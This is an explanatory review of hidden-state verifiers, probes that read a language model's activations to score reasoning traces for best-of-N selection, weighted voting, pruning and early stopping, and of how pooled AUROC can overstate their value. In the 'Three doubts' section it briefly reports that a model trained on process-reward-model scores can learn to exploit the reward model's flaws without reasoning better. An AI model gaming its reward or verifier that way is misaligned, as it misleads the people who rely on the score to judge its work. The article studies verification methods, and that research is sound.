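# How reliable are verifiers that read a model's own hidden states when they choose and prune reasoning?

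## What a hidden-state verifier is and how its score is used

A hidden-state verifier is a small program that reads a large language model's internal activations and outputs a score estimating whether the answer the model has written, or is still writing, is right. So far, it has been used mainly on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics. A common way to get better results on such problems is to have the model attempt each one many times and then choose which attempt to trust. A second model can choose by reading the text of every attempt, but this takes a lot of computation. A hidden-state verifier instead uses activations that the first model has already computed. Research groups have built quite a few of these verifiers since 2025, but how reliable their scores are is still an open question.

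### From hidden state to score

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To pick the next token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token. This vector is the token's hidden state at that layer. It depends on all the text before it, so a hidden state near the end of a long piece of reasoning can carry information about all of that reasoning.

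A model produces a hidden state at every layer for every token, so designers of verifiers have to choose which ones to use. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used models with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer. If such a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it produces 320,000 vectors, or about 1.3 billion numbers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, keep only the last layer's vector at the end of each stretch of reasoning that arrives at an answer. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden States as Early Signals*, keep the last layer's vector at every paragraph break.

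The classifier that turns such a vector into a score is a probe. Building one takes a set of problems with known answers. The researchers let the model attempt each problem many times, which gives them a pile of traces (a trace is the reasoning from one attempt, together with its final answer). A script compares each final answer with the known one and labels the trace 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The researchers then fit the probe to predict the label from the hidden state *h*. The simplest kind is linear:

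score = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The probe multiplies each number in *h* by a weight in *w*, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b*, but not the language model, until correct traces tend to score high and incorrect ones low. Many groups add one small layer between input and output, though Zhang and colleagues found that a linear probe was often enough.

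The label records only whether the final answer is correct, so a trace that contains mistakes but still reaches the right answer gets a 1. Liang and colleagues also give every step the label of its whole trace, because labelling steps individually requires too many resources. They acknowledge that this makes the labels noisy. A high score therefore predicts that the final answer will be correct, which is a weaker claim than that the reasoning is sound.

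Some hidden-state verifiers work differently from this type of probe. *CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures how close a trace's hidden states are to the average for past successful traces. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) trains a small network only to rank traces, so its score is not a probability.

### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 42 and a model makes eight attempts at it, with these invented scores:

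| Trace | Final answer | Score halfway | Score at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 36 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 42 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 36 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 42 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 36 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 50 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 42 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 36 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

A trace picked at random is right three times in eight. Majority voting ignores the scores and returns the most common answer, here 36, which is wrong. The method became popular through *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which reported large gains on arithmetic from sampling up to 40 outputs per problem. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that many routes lead to the correct answer, while mistakes are likely to scatter across different answers. But sometimes many samples give the same wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*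 (2026) found a positive but weak correlation between agreement and correctness, no higher than 0.6 in any of the twelve settings it examined. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority answer of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time even when at least 80% of its samples agreed.

Oracle accuracy, or pass@N, is the share of problems on which at least one of the N traces is correct. This problem counts as a success because three traces reach 42. No method of choosing among the traces can exceed oracle accuracy, so the gap between it and majority-voting accuracy is the most a verifier can gain over majority voting.

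Best-of-N selection returns the trace with the highest score. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used it with a verifier that judged the text of school-level maths solutions, and a hidden-state score can replace that verifier's score. Because a single overrated trace can decide the result, best-of-N also gets the example in the table wrong, picking trace 6 and returning 50.

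Weighted voting adds up the scores of the traces that reach each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. The right answer, 42, wins with 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.60 = 2.10, against 1.30 for 36 and 0.85 for 50. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which a trace with score *c* gets a vote proportional to e^(c/T), where T is adjustable. A large T makes all votes nearly equal, which is majority voting, and with a T close to zero the top-scoring trace decides the answer, which is best-of-N. With the scores above, T = 2 returns 36, T = 1 returns 42 and T = 0.1 returns 50, so the choice of T can matter as much as the choice of verifier. A good weighting also reduces the number of samples needed. Taubenfeld and colleagues calculate that if a model gives the right one of two possible answers 60% of the time, majority voting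 needs 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy, while a vote that counts correct answers double needs fewer than ten.

Pruning uses the score before the traces are finished. If the system ends the four lowest-scoring traces at the halfway point, it drops 1, 4, 5 and 8 and, if all traces would have been the same length, saves a quarter of the tokens. Traces 2, 3, 6 and 7 run to the end, and a plain majority among them returns 42. But trace 4 was correct, and its score would have risen to 0.70. A pruned trace can't be recovered later in the run, so a misleadingly low score can do more harm in pruning than in weighting. Liang, Huang and colleagues' system prunes in a similar way whenever the graphics processor runs out of memory.

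Early stopping uses the score to decide when to end a single trace. Suppose the model is two thirds of the way through trace 2 when it reaches 42, and it would spend the rest re-checking that answer. If the score is already 0.80 and the rule is to stop at 0.75, the run ends there and a third of the tokens are saved. Zhang and colleagues use their probe this way. The same rule would also accept the wrong answer in trace 6.

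### Why the idea attracts people

The established alternative is a process reward model (PRM), a separate model that scores each reasoning step from its text. *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling* (2025) averages the step scores for each solution and selects the solution with the highest average. PRMs often have billions of parameters and must process every trace again from the beginning. They are also expensive to train because, as *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) notes, they need labels for individual steps.

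A hidden-state verifier avoids most of this computation. The generating model already computes its hidden states to produce text, so only the probe's arithmetic is added. Li and Zhu estimate that their verifier needs about five orders of magnitude less computation per trace than a seven-billion-parameter PRM. Liang, Huang and colleagues report that their scorer adds less than one millionth of the computation used for generation. Their formula gives a few millionths for the model sizes they list, but either amount is negligible.

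The method still requires generating the N traces, which takes nearly all the computation. It also requires access to the model's internals, which outside users of a commercial model do not normally have.

### Ranking and calibration

Researchers usually report the quality of a score as AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct trace scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. It matters whether the two traces attempt the same problem. Pooled AUROC draws them from a mixture of many problems, while within-problem AUROC compares only traces that attempt the same one.

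A score's pooled AUROC can be much higher than its within-problem AUROC, as an example with four traces shows. On an easy problem, the model produces two correct traces, which score 0.9 and 0.8. On a hard problem, it produces a correct trace that scores 0.2 and an incorrect one that scores 0.3. Pooling pairs each of the three correct traces with the incorrect one. The correct trace scores higher in two of the three pairs, so the pooled AUROC is 0.67. Within problems, the only such pair is on the hard problem, where the correct trace scores lower, so the within-problem AUROC is 0. A system that used this score for best-of-2 would get the easy problem right, because both traces are correct, and the hard one wrong. Picking at random would do better on average, because it would get the hard problem right half the time.

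Best-of-N and voting compare only traces on the same problem, so within-problem AUROC is the relevant measure. Papers average it differently. Taubenfeld and colleagues pool the pairs from all problems, which gives more weight to problems with an even mix of right and wrong traces, while Li and Zhu compute one value per problem and average those. A high within-problem AUROC does not guarantee that best-of-N will choose a correct answer. In the table of eight traces, correct traces score higher than incorrect ones in 12 of the 15 possible pairs, an AUROC of 0.80, but best-of-8 still returns the wrong answer because an incorrect trace has the highest score.

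A score is calibrated if it matches how often traces are correct, so that about 70% of traces scoring around 0.7 are correct. Early stopping depends on calibration because it compares the score with a fixed threshold. Ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would ruin the calibration without changing any AUROC or best-of-N choice.

The reverse failure is more misleading, as an example from Taubenfeld and colleagues shows. Suppose a model gets 95% of its attempts right on easy questions and 5% on hard ones, and the verifier gives every attempt at an easy question 0.95 and every attempt at a hard one 0.05. The score is perfectly calibrated, and with equal numbers of easy and hard questions its pooled AUROC is 0.95. But because all attempts at a given question get the same score, its within-problem AUROC is 0.5 and it is useless for choosing among them.

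Taubenfeld and colleagues found something similar with real scores when they compared four ways of getting a confidence score out of a model, none of them based on a probe. The best-calibrated method had an average calibration error of 0.005 but ranked the correct answer first in only 52% of within-question pairs. Weighted voting with its scores matched majority voting's accuracy with 10% fewer samples. Another method, with a calibration error six times as large, ranked 62% of pairs correctly and needed 46% fewer samples. So a fairly weak ranking signal can be useful in a vote, provided it carries information about the individual attempt.

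### Where the idea came from

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested whether Anthropic models could judge their own answers. One method showed the model an answer it had proposed and measured the probability it gave to the reply "True". Another added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. This predictor is a forerunner of the probe, although the researchers retrained the whole model along with it. Because its input doesn't include an answer, it cannot rank attempts at the same question. Kadavath and colleagues also noted that it might be learning how hard a question is in general. After training on trivia alone, it reached an AUROC of 0.86 on trivia but 0.61 on a word-prediction task. Adding that task and two others to the training raised the word-prediction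 AUROC to 0.85.

Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on the hidden states of an unmodified language model. They used 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and always tested the classifier on a topic it had not seen. Average accuracy was 71% for one model and 83% for the other, using the best layer of each. On 245 sentences that the weaker model had written itself, accuracy was at most 64%, but it rose to 71% when they moved the cut-off between "true" and "false", so poor calibration seems to have caused much of the problem.

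Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that a probe's performance depends heavily on which token it reads. On maths questions with Mistral-7b-instruct, a probe at the last token had an AUROC of 0.74, while a probe at the tokens that spell out the answer had 0.92. Using the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question raised accuracy on all three tasks they tried, by 30 to 40 points on some types of question where the model seldom favoured the right answer. They presented this as a diagnostic and did not recommend it as a way to fix errors. Probes trained on one dataset and tested on another rarely did better than the model's output probabilities alone.

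### Three doubts

The verifier's signal may be too weak to choose reliably between traces for the same problem. A high pooled AUROC can come largely from separating easy problems from hard ones, and the verifier may be much worse at separating right traces from wrong ones within a problem. At a within-problem AUROC of 0.6, a verifier given one right and one wrong trace picks the right one 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice.

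A verifier's reliability may also depend on its training distribution. A probe learns whatever separates correct from incorrect traces in its training data, which may be specific to one kind of problem or one model. Results from Kadavath and colleagues and from Orgad and colleagues both suggest this.

Finally, search may exploit the verifier's errors. *VeriGate* (2026) describes how a model trained with PRM scores as its reward can learn to exploit the PRM's flaws without reasoning any better. Choosing among finished traces doesn't train the model, but it still favours traces that the verifier overrates. If one trace in a hundred is wrong but gets a near-perfect score, as trace 6 did, a batch of eight independent traces has about an 8% chance of containing at least one such trace, and a batch of 64 has about a 47% chance.

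## Offline tests: does the score read the attempt or only the difficulty of the problem?

Researchers can check offline, on traces already collected and marked, whether a score separates right attempts from wrong ones at the same problem. Many published tests report only an AUROC pooled across problems, which a probe can raise just by detecting which problems are hard.

Hidden states contain information about difficulty. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained linear probes on hidden states taken after a model had read the question but before it wrote anything. For one small maths model, the probe predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.84, averaged over three sets of maths problems. Similar probes predicted how hard school students had found competition problems, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez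 Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained such probes on trivia questions and found that they also predicted success on other sets of factual questions. These probes run before any attempt exists, so they can only use information about the question and the model's general chances of answering it correctly. Later hidden states also depend on the question, so a probe that reads them may use the same information.

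### Splitting pooled AUROC in two

AUROC is the share of pairs, each made up of one correct and one incorrect trace, that a score ranks correctly. Suppose problem *q* has c_q correct traces and w_q incorrect ones, and the whole test set has C correct and W incorrect. Pooling gives C × W pairs, and Σ c_q w_q of them join two attempts at the same problem. The same-problem share is

λ = Σ c_q w_q / (C × W)

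If the score gets a fraction A_same of the same-problem pairs right and a fraction A_diff of the others, with ties counting as half, then

pooled AUROC = λ × A_same + (1 − λ) × A_diff

Here A_same is the within-problem AUROC, averaged so that problems with more pairs count for more.

Bulut (2026) draws two consequences from this formula in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*. First, a predictor that uses only the question gives any two attempts at the same problem the same score, so its within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5, however well it judges difficulty. Second, if the test set has only one attempt per problem, then for every problem either c_q or w_q is zero, so λ is zero. The pooled figure then compares no two attempts at the same problem, and difficulty alone could produce any value it takes.

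Sampling more attempts makes λ positive, but it stays small. With M problems and the same number of attempts at each, λ is at most 1/M, so with 500 problems at least 99.8% of the pairs compare attempts at different problems. λ equals 1/M when all the problems are equally hard, and it falls as difficulty varies, because problems that the model always or never solves have no same-problem pairs.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example with two programming tasks from Django, a web framework. An AI agent attempted each task ten times, succeeding nine times on one and once on the other. Their predictor scores each run only by its task's failure rate. The ten successes and ten failures make 100 pairs. In 18 of these, both runs come from the same task, so their scores tie and each pair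 counts as half. The predictor correctly ranks the 81 pairs that match a success on the easy task with a failure on the hard one, and gets the one remaining pair wrong. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.90, while the within-task AUROC is 0.50.

Pooling can also rank two methods in the wrong order. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) makes this point about results pooled over several datasets and relates it to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are merged. Suppose λ is 0.01. A score with A_same = 0.50 and A_diff = 0.90 has a pooled AUROC of 0.90, while a second score with A_same = 0.70 and A_diff = 0.75 has a pooled AUROC of 0.75. Only the second could help in best-of-N, even though its pooled AUROC is lower.

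### The two parts in real data

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured both parts on the same responses. They ran five reasoning models on GPQA and on two years of AIME, a school mathematics competition. Their scores measured token-level certainty, computed from the model's output probabilities rather than its hidden states. The main score was the logit gap between the most probable next token and the twentieth most probable, averaged over the response.

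On average, 99.05% of the pairs came from different questions. The logit gap ranked 80.1% of those correctly, but only 58.3% of the same-question pairs. Putting these averages into the formula gives

0.9905 × 0.801 + 0.0095 × 0.583 ≈ 0.799

Same-question pairs hardly affect the pooled AUROC, which would have been 0.803 if the logit gap had ranked all of them correctly and 0.793 if it had ranked all of them wrongly.

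The pooled AUROC can be misleading for individual models. For one of Google's Gemma 4 models, the pooled AUROC was 0.763, but the same-question figure was 0.498, which is no better than chance. For Qwen3-32B, the two figures were 0.846 and 0.642, so that model's certainty did carry some information about the attempt.

Part of the advantage across questions comes from questions that a model always or never gets right. Zhou and colleagues also measured how well a question's average certainty predicted the model's accuracy on it. The score was 0.740, where 0.5 is chance, and it fell to 0.666 when they kept only questions with both right and wrong responses. The within-question AUROC, with each question counting equally, was 0.615. The difference between 0.666 and 0.615 was small enough to be due to chance.

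### Predictions from the first few tokens

Hidden states could contain information about the attempt that output probabilities lack, so probes that read them need their own test. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) reports that after Qwen3-8B had written only four tokens of reasoning, a linear probe predicted whether the model would solve the problem, with an AUROC of 0.84.

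David used 750 easy and 750 hard maths problems, with one attempt at each, so λ was zero. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a predictor given only each problem's group would have an AUROC of about 0.77. The probe also predicted correctness within each group, with an AUROC of 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones, but problems within a group still differ in difficulty.

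Bulut first measured how well problem difficulty alone predicts whether an attempt is correct when attempts at different problems are pooled. The data were 192,315 public attempts by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at 91,573 problems. Bulut scored each attempt by the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem, which for 92% of problems meant a single other attempt. This score uses nothing from the trace of the attempt being scored, yet its pooled AUROC was 0.873.

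Bulut then reconstructed David's experiment with public data from a different model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had attempted each of 128 maths problems 256 times. After four tokens, the probe's pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to David's figure. Twenty-two of the problems had enough right and wrong attempts for a within-problem test, on which the same probe's AUROC was 0.496 (95% confidence interval 0.466 to 0.527). The within-problem AUROC was indistinguishable from chance at all ten points Bulut tested, from 4 to 512 tokens. The pooled AUROC dropped to about 0.55 by 32 tokens, which Bulut explains by saying that the probe picks up information left over from the prompt, and that this information fades as the model writes.

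A probe trained on pooled data might learn difficulty and miss a weaker signal about the attempt. To check, Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state, which removes what all its attempts have in common, and trained a new probe on what was left. This probe was at chance after four tokens, reached 0.556 after 32, and stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. Separate probes for each problem found a strong signal in three of the 22 problems, which accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of those problems, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning.

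Bulut also used two small models to test whether 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens, some based on hidden states, improved on a prediction from facts about the question. The analysis was fixed in advance. AUROC on 33 held-out runs rose from 0.83 to 0.85, with a confidence interval for the gain of −0.054 to +0.167. That interval is too wide to rule out a useful gain, so the within-problem result is the stronger evidence.

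### Other results in doubt

These tests affect David's result most directly, although Bulut used a different model and did not show that David's probe fails within problems. Bulut also lists other studies with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.95 that report no question-only baseline. One is *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026), whose probe reached 0.95 on finished traces from Qwen2.5-3B and 0.79 from the first reasoning step alone.

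Yuan and colleagues compared traces within problems, but only finished ones. They generated five traces for each of 50 problems and compared the probe's scores on problems that had both right and wrong traces. For Qwen2.5-3B there were 18 such problems, and the scores of right and wrong traces differed by 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, this implies an AUROC of about 0.65, far below 0.95. For Qwen2.5-14B the difference was only 0.13 standard deviations, which implies an AUROC of about 0.54 under the same assumption. When they used the Qwen2.5-3B probe to choose among 12 traces, the chosen trace was right on 62% of problems, compared with 75% for majority voting.

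The probe built by Zhang and colleagues is a less clear case. It predicts whether a model's intermediate answers are correct, and a single trace can contain both right and wrong ones. It could do this even before the model had finished writing an intermediate answer, though it predicted best just before the answer appeared. Bulut predicts, but has not shown, that the reported performance would shrink substantially against a question-only baseline and in a within-problem test.

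### Agents that attempt the same task repeatedly

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found the same pattern in agents, which are models that work through a task over many turns, for instance by reading and editing code. They used three public collections with about 154,000 runs in total, in which agents had attempted the same tasks several times. Their reference point was a "difficulty oracle" that scores a run by how often the same model fails the same task. These are the results for the largest collection:

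| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difficulty oracle | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

For the pooled figure, the researchers calculate the oracle's score for each run from the other runs of the same task, so that a run's own result can't help predict it. Within a task, this method would rank every failure above every success. If three of eight runs succeed, for example, each successful run would score 2/7 and each failed run 3/7. For the within-task figure, they therefore use the plain average of all the runs, which gives every run the same score.

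In the other two collections, predictors based on observable behaviour early in a run, such as message lengths, error messages and repetition, scored between 0.49 and 0.54 within task. Their pooled scores were 0.66 to 0.75. The hidden-state tests used two open models that had each attempted 500 programming tasks ten times. Probes reading the first one to ten turns averaged 0.509 within task for one model and 0.513 for the other. For the second model, the data ruled out values above about 0.554. Yet hidden states almost perfectly identified a task's code repository, with AUROCs of up to 1.00, and a probe could use that information to separate hard tasks from easy ones.

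Failures were easier to predict in weaker models. Among 17 models in one collection, predicting failure from observable behaviour gave a within-task AUROC of 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The models also differ in other ways, so strength may not be the cause. Still, good results on a small model are a poor guide to how a verifier would perform on a strong one.

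### Evidence of a signal about the attempt

Results are weakest early in a trace, and the evidence for a signal is better near the end. In the certainty study, the opening of a response predicted the question's difficulty well but was almost no help in predicting whether that response was right. The signal about the individual response was strongest near its end, and scoring only the final-answer tokens gave an average within-question AUROC of 0.633.

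Probes on finished answers can do better than this. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested six diffusion language models, which write code by repeatedly revising a partly blank text. Their probes reached AUROCs of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 when comparing only attempts at the same programming problem. They chose each model's best layer without a separate test set, which probably inflates these figures a little. To check that the probe wasn't just recognising a style of code, they made small edits such as changing "<" to "<=". On 392 edited programs, the probe still separated working from broken ones with an AUROC of 0.67. However, the models' own output confidence did about as well as the probe on finished code, so judging finished code may not require access to hidden states.

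Early signals do sometimes appear. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) found a within-question AUROC of 0.74 after 48 tokens on synthetic logic questions, though from only 73 pairs.

### What a difficulty score is good for

A score that measures only difficulty can still support decisions that compare problems, such as when to abstain. In the Django example, refusing the harder task would raise the agent's success rate from 50% to 90%, even though the predictor can't distinguish between runs of the same task. Pooled AUROC is a reasonable measure for that purpose if the mix of problems in the test resembles the mix in use.

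Another decision is which model to use. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to send each question to one of several models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this routing matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost.

Difficulty can also determine how many attempts to make. *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* (2026) uses a probe's estimate of difficulty to reduce the computation needed for majority voting. The estimate rises with the official difficulty level of maths problems. Zhou and colleagues used certainty over the first 1,000 tokens instead. Their system samples responses to a question until 32 of them have started with high certainty or it has sampled 256, so hard questions get more attempts. With majority voting, the system reached 78.4% accuracy, compared with 78.7% when every question got 256 responses, and generated 82% fewer tokens. Weighting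 the votes by certainty over the last 500 tokens, where the signal about the individual response is stronger, raised accuracy to 79.5%.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared the two kinds of decision directly by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget. With a budget of two million tokens, one model solved 162 tasks on average when tasks were chosen by their estimated chance of success per token, and 53 when they were taken in turn. The estimates relied on another model's results on the same tasks and on known average token use, and a system facing new tasks would have neither.

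With the other model, adding a rule to abort runs after five turns if they looked likely to fail brought no improvement over choosing tasks alone, at any budget. In simulations with better predictors, aborting runs began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, and about 0.93 with five million.

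## Controlled comparisons: what hidden states add to text, length and output confidence

A score from hidden states can track the individual attempt and still be redundant, because the length of a trace, the wording of its sentences or the probabilities of its tokens may predict correctness equally well. A model computes its hidden states from the text so far, so anyone with the same text and a copy of the model could work out everything they contain. In practice, a probe's value depends on how much it adds to a method that reads only the output and uses little compute.

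Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, write this as

gain = AUROC(baseline + hidden states) − AUROC(baseline)

The gain from adding a probe to the baseline depends on whether the probe catches errors that the baseline misses. A probe with a high AUROC can therefore add almost nothing, and one that performs worse than the baseline on its own can still be useful.

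### Text features

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of comparison on long reasoning in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, open models with four and eight billion parameters, each attempted 35,854 hard maths problems, usually four times per problem, which gave 144,000 traces per model. About 20% of the smaller model's traces were wrong, and 17% of the larger model's. The probe was a small transformer with about 16 million parameters. It read hidden states from layers 23 and 24 at one token in every step of a trace, where a step was a stretch of at least 400 tokens. The researchers trained it on roughly 70% of the problems and tested it on the rest.

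One baseline for the probe was a classifier built from decision trees that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks (judged by lists of cue words), how long its sentences are, and where in the trace the final answer appears. A probe would count as using information in the hidden states only if its AUROC beat the strongest baseline's by at least 0.05, a margin set before any probe was evaluated.

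| Predictor of a correct answer | AUROC, Qwen3-4B | AUROC, Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression on the eleven features | 0.755 | 0.738 |
| Decision trees on the same features | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.814 | 0.809 |

The probe scored about 0.036 higher for both models, a difference well outside the range of chance but short of the margin. Adding its score to the eleven features improved the result by 0.037 for the smaller model and 0.041 for the larger. So the hidden states contributed something, though a few crude counts were enough to get most of the probe's performance.

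The 0.05 margin is a convention, and whether the probe passed depended on the baseline. Against the logistic regression, which used the same eleven features less effectively, the probe would have passed for both models. An extraction error may also have lowered the probe's score. It shifted the readings by up to 512 tokens, so in about half the traces the reading meant for the final step came from an earlier step. All these figures are pooled over problems, so differences in problem difficulty could be raising the scores of both the probe and the baseline.

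Text features do even better when wrong answers look different from right ones. In one experiment in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026), models wrote the conclusions of logical arguments. For a model with four billion parameters, ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for hidden-state probes. The text features did well because these models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions.

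Those figures use labels from two language-model judges. When the researchers labelled answers by keyword overlap instead, the probes seemed to do about as well as the text features (0.856 and 0.870, respectively). Keyword-overlap labels depend partly on how the answer looks, so a probe can predict them without detecting anything about the logic.

Another language model can extract more information from text than a list of features can. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's own hidden states or a different model's. On standard evaluations, the model's own states had no advantage. The researchers suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right. The probes used hidden states from the question alone, so the result is better evidence about predicting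 difficulty than about choosing between attempts.

### Which wrong traces the probe misses

Subhnil and colleagues also looked at which wrong traces their probe overrated. They cut each wrong trace at a series of steps, had the model continue from each cut 8 or 16 times, and recorded the share of these continuations, called rollouts, that reached the right answer. If V_t is that share after step t, the best reachable value at step t is the highest share from there on:

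V*_t = max V_s over all s ≥ t

A trace counts as recoverable at step t as long as V*_t is above 0.1. This gives three types of failure:

- A capability gap is unrecoverable from the start, because the model almost never reaches the right answer from any point.
- A ruined trace starts out recoverable and stops being so at one particular step. The model might have a sound approach, make a sign error, and then build on it. (The paper calls these traces PITs.)
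- A near miss is recoverable at every step the researchers tested, but the answer is still wrong.

The probe "misses" a wrong trace if its score at the end is 0.5 or higher.

| Failure type | Share of Qwen3-8B's wrong traces | Missed, Qwen3-4B | Missed, Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gap | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Ruined by one step | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 9% | 49% | 47% |

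Even a probe that is well calibrated overall can have rates like these. More than 80% of the traces are right, so a calibrated probe gives most traces a score above 0.5, including many wrong ones. A stricter cut-off would catch more wrong traces but also reject more right ones.

The order of the scores matters more for choosing between traces. By the end of a ruined trace, almost every continuation gives a wrong answer, while a near miss still has a reasonable chance of leading to the right one. For Qwen3-8B, a random ruined trace outscored a random near miss 76% of the time, so the probe usually gave higher scores to the traces that were more firmly wrong. It may partly be measuring how settled an answer is, though the study doesn't test this.

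Some of the difference could come from other properties of the traces. After the researchers controlled for length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the chance of success at the start, the probe still missed ruined traces more often than near misses, by 12.5 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 3.7 for Qwen3-4B. They had decided in advance to disregard differences below 8 points, which rules out the Qwen3-4B result.

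The blind spot depends on how the probe is trained, not only on the hidden states. A second probe read the same states but learned from rollout results on the incorrect traces, and it ranked ruined traces above near misses only 40% of the time. The two probes also differed in other parts of their training, so the labels may not fully explain the difference. Subhnil and colleagues didn't break down the text classifier's misses by failure type, so it may have the same blind spot.

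### Trace length and the step that ruins a trace

A verifier that could find the ruining step would be valuable, because the model could go back to just before it and try again. The simplest way to guess the step is to use the length of the trace. In a trace of L steps, the length rule picks

t = round(f × (L − 1))

where f is a single number fitted on other problems. With f = 0.75, the rule picks step 15 in any trace of 21 steps. It works fairly well because ruining steps tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through for Qwen3-4B and 75% for Qwen3-8B.

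Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to find the ruining step, using the whole finished trace as input. On 2,289 ruined traces from Qwen3-4B, the probe came within two steps of the ruining step 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the length rule. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. For Qwen3-8B, they tested only a probe that predicts rollout results, which scored 42.9% against 50.3% for the length rule.

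Hidden states may contain slightly more information than the length rule captures. Averaging five of the step-finding probes beat the length rule by 2.6 points, with a confidence interval that only just excluded zero, but under a second training setup the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. The labels are noisy because each is based on only a few rollouts at every second step. Subhnil and colleagues think this noise is the main reason the probes did no better.

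The study's only clear pass used features from a transcoder, a network that re-expresses the computation in one part of a layer as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero. Using these features from one wrong trace per problem, a classifier separated capability gaps from ruined traces with an AUROC of 0.721 for Qwen3-8B. The best of twelve baselines that used no internals reached 0.666, so the classifier cleared the margin. For Qwen3-4B, its advantage of 0.049 fell just short. The same kind of classifier on ordinary hidden states scored below the best baseline for both models, so a simple probe can miss information that is present inside a model.

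### Output confidence as a control

What a probe reads from hidden states probably also overlaps with the model's confidence in its own tokens. The final hidden state determines the probabilities of the next token, so a probe may do well simply by reconstructing them. Carmichael (2026) measured this overlap in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, using linear probes that estimate how badly a model will predict each next token in a text.

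For GPT-2, a small older model, the probe's score had a rank correlation of 0.514 with the model's actual error. When Carmichael controlled for the probability of the top token and the size of the activation vector, the correlation dropped to 0.289. Across 14 models from six families, these controls removed an average of 60.3% of the correlation, ranging from 44% to 76%.

The 60.3% figure doesn't carry over directly to verifiers, because guessing the next token is a different task from solving a problem, and Carmichael limits the claim to next-token prediction. But it is a good reason to distrust a probe result reported without a confidence baseline. The amount of signal that remained also varied by model. In Pythia, a family of similarly trained models, the remaining correlation was about 0.10 in three models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, and between 0.21 and 0.38 in six with other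 configurations. Where signal remains, it can be useful. On question-answering tasks, a probe that flagged 20% of answers caught about one in eight of the confident errors that output confidence had missed.

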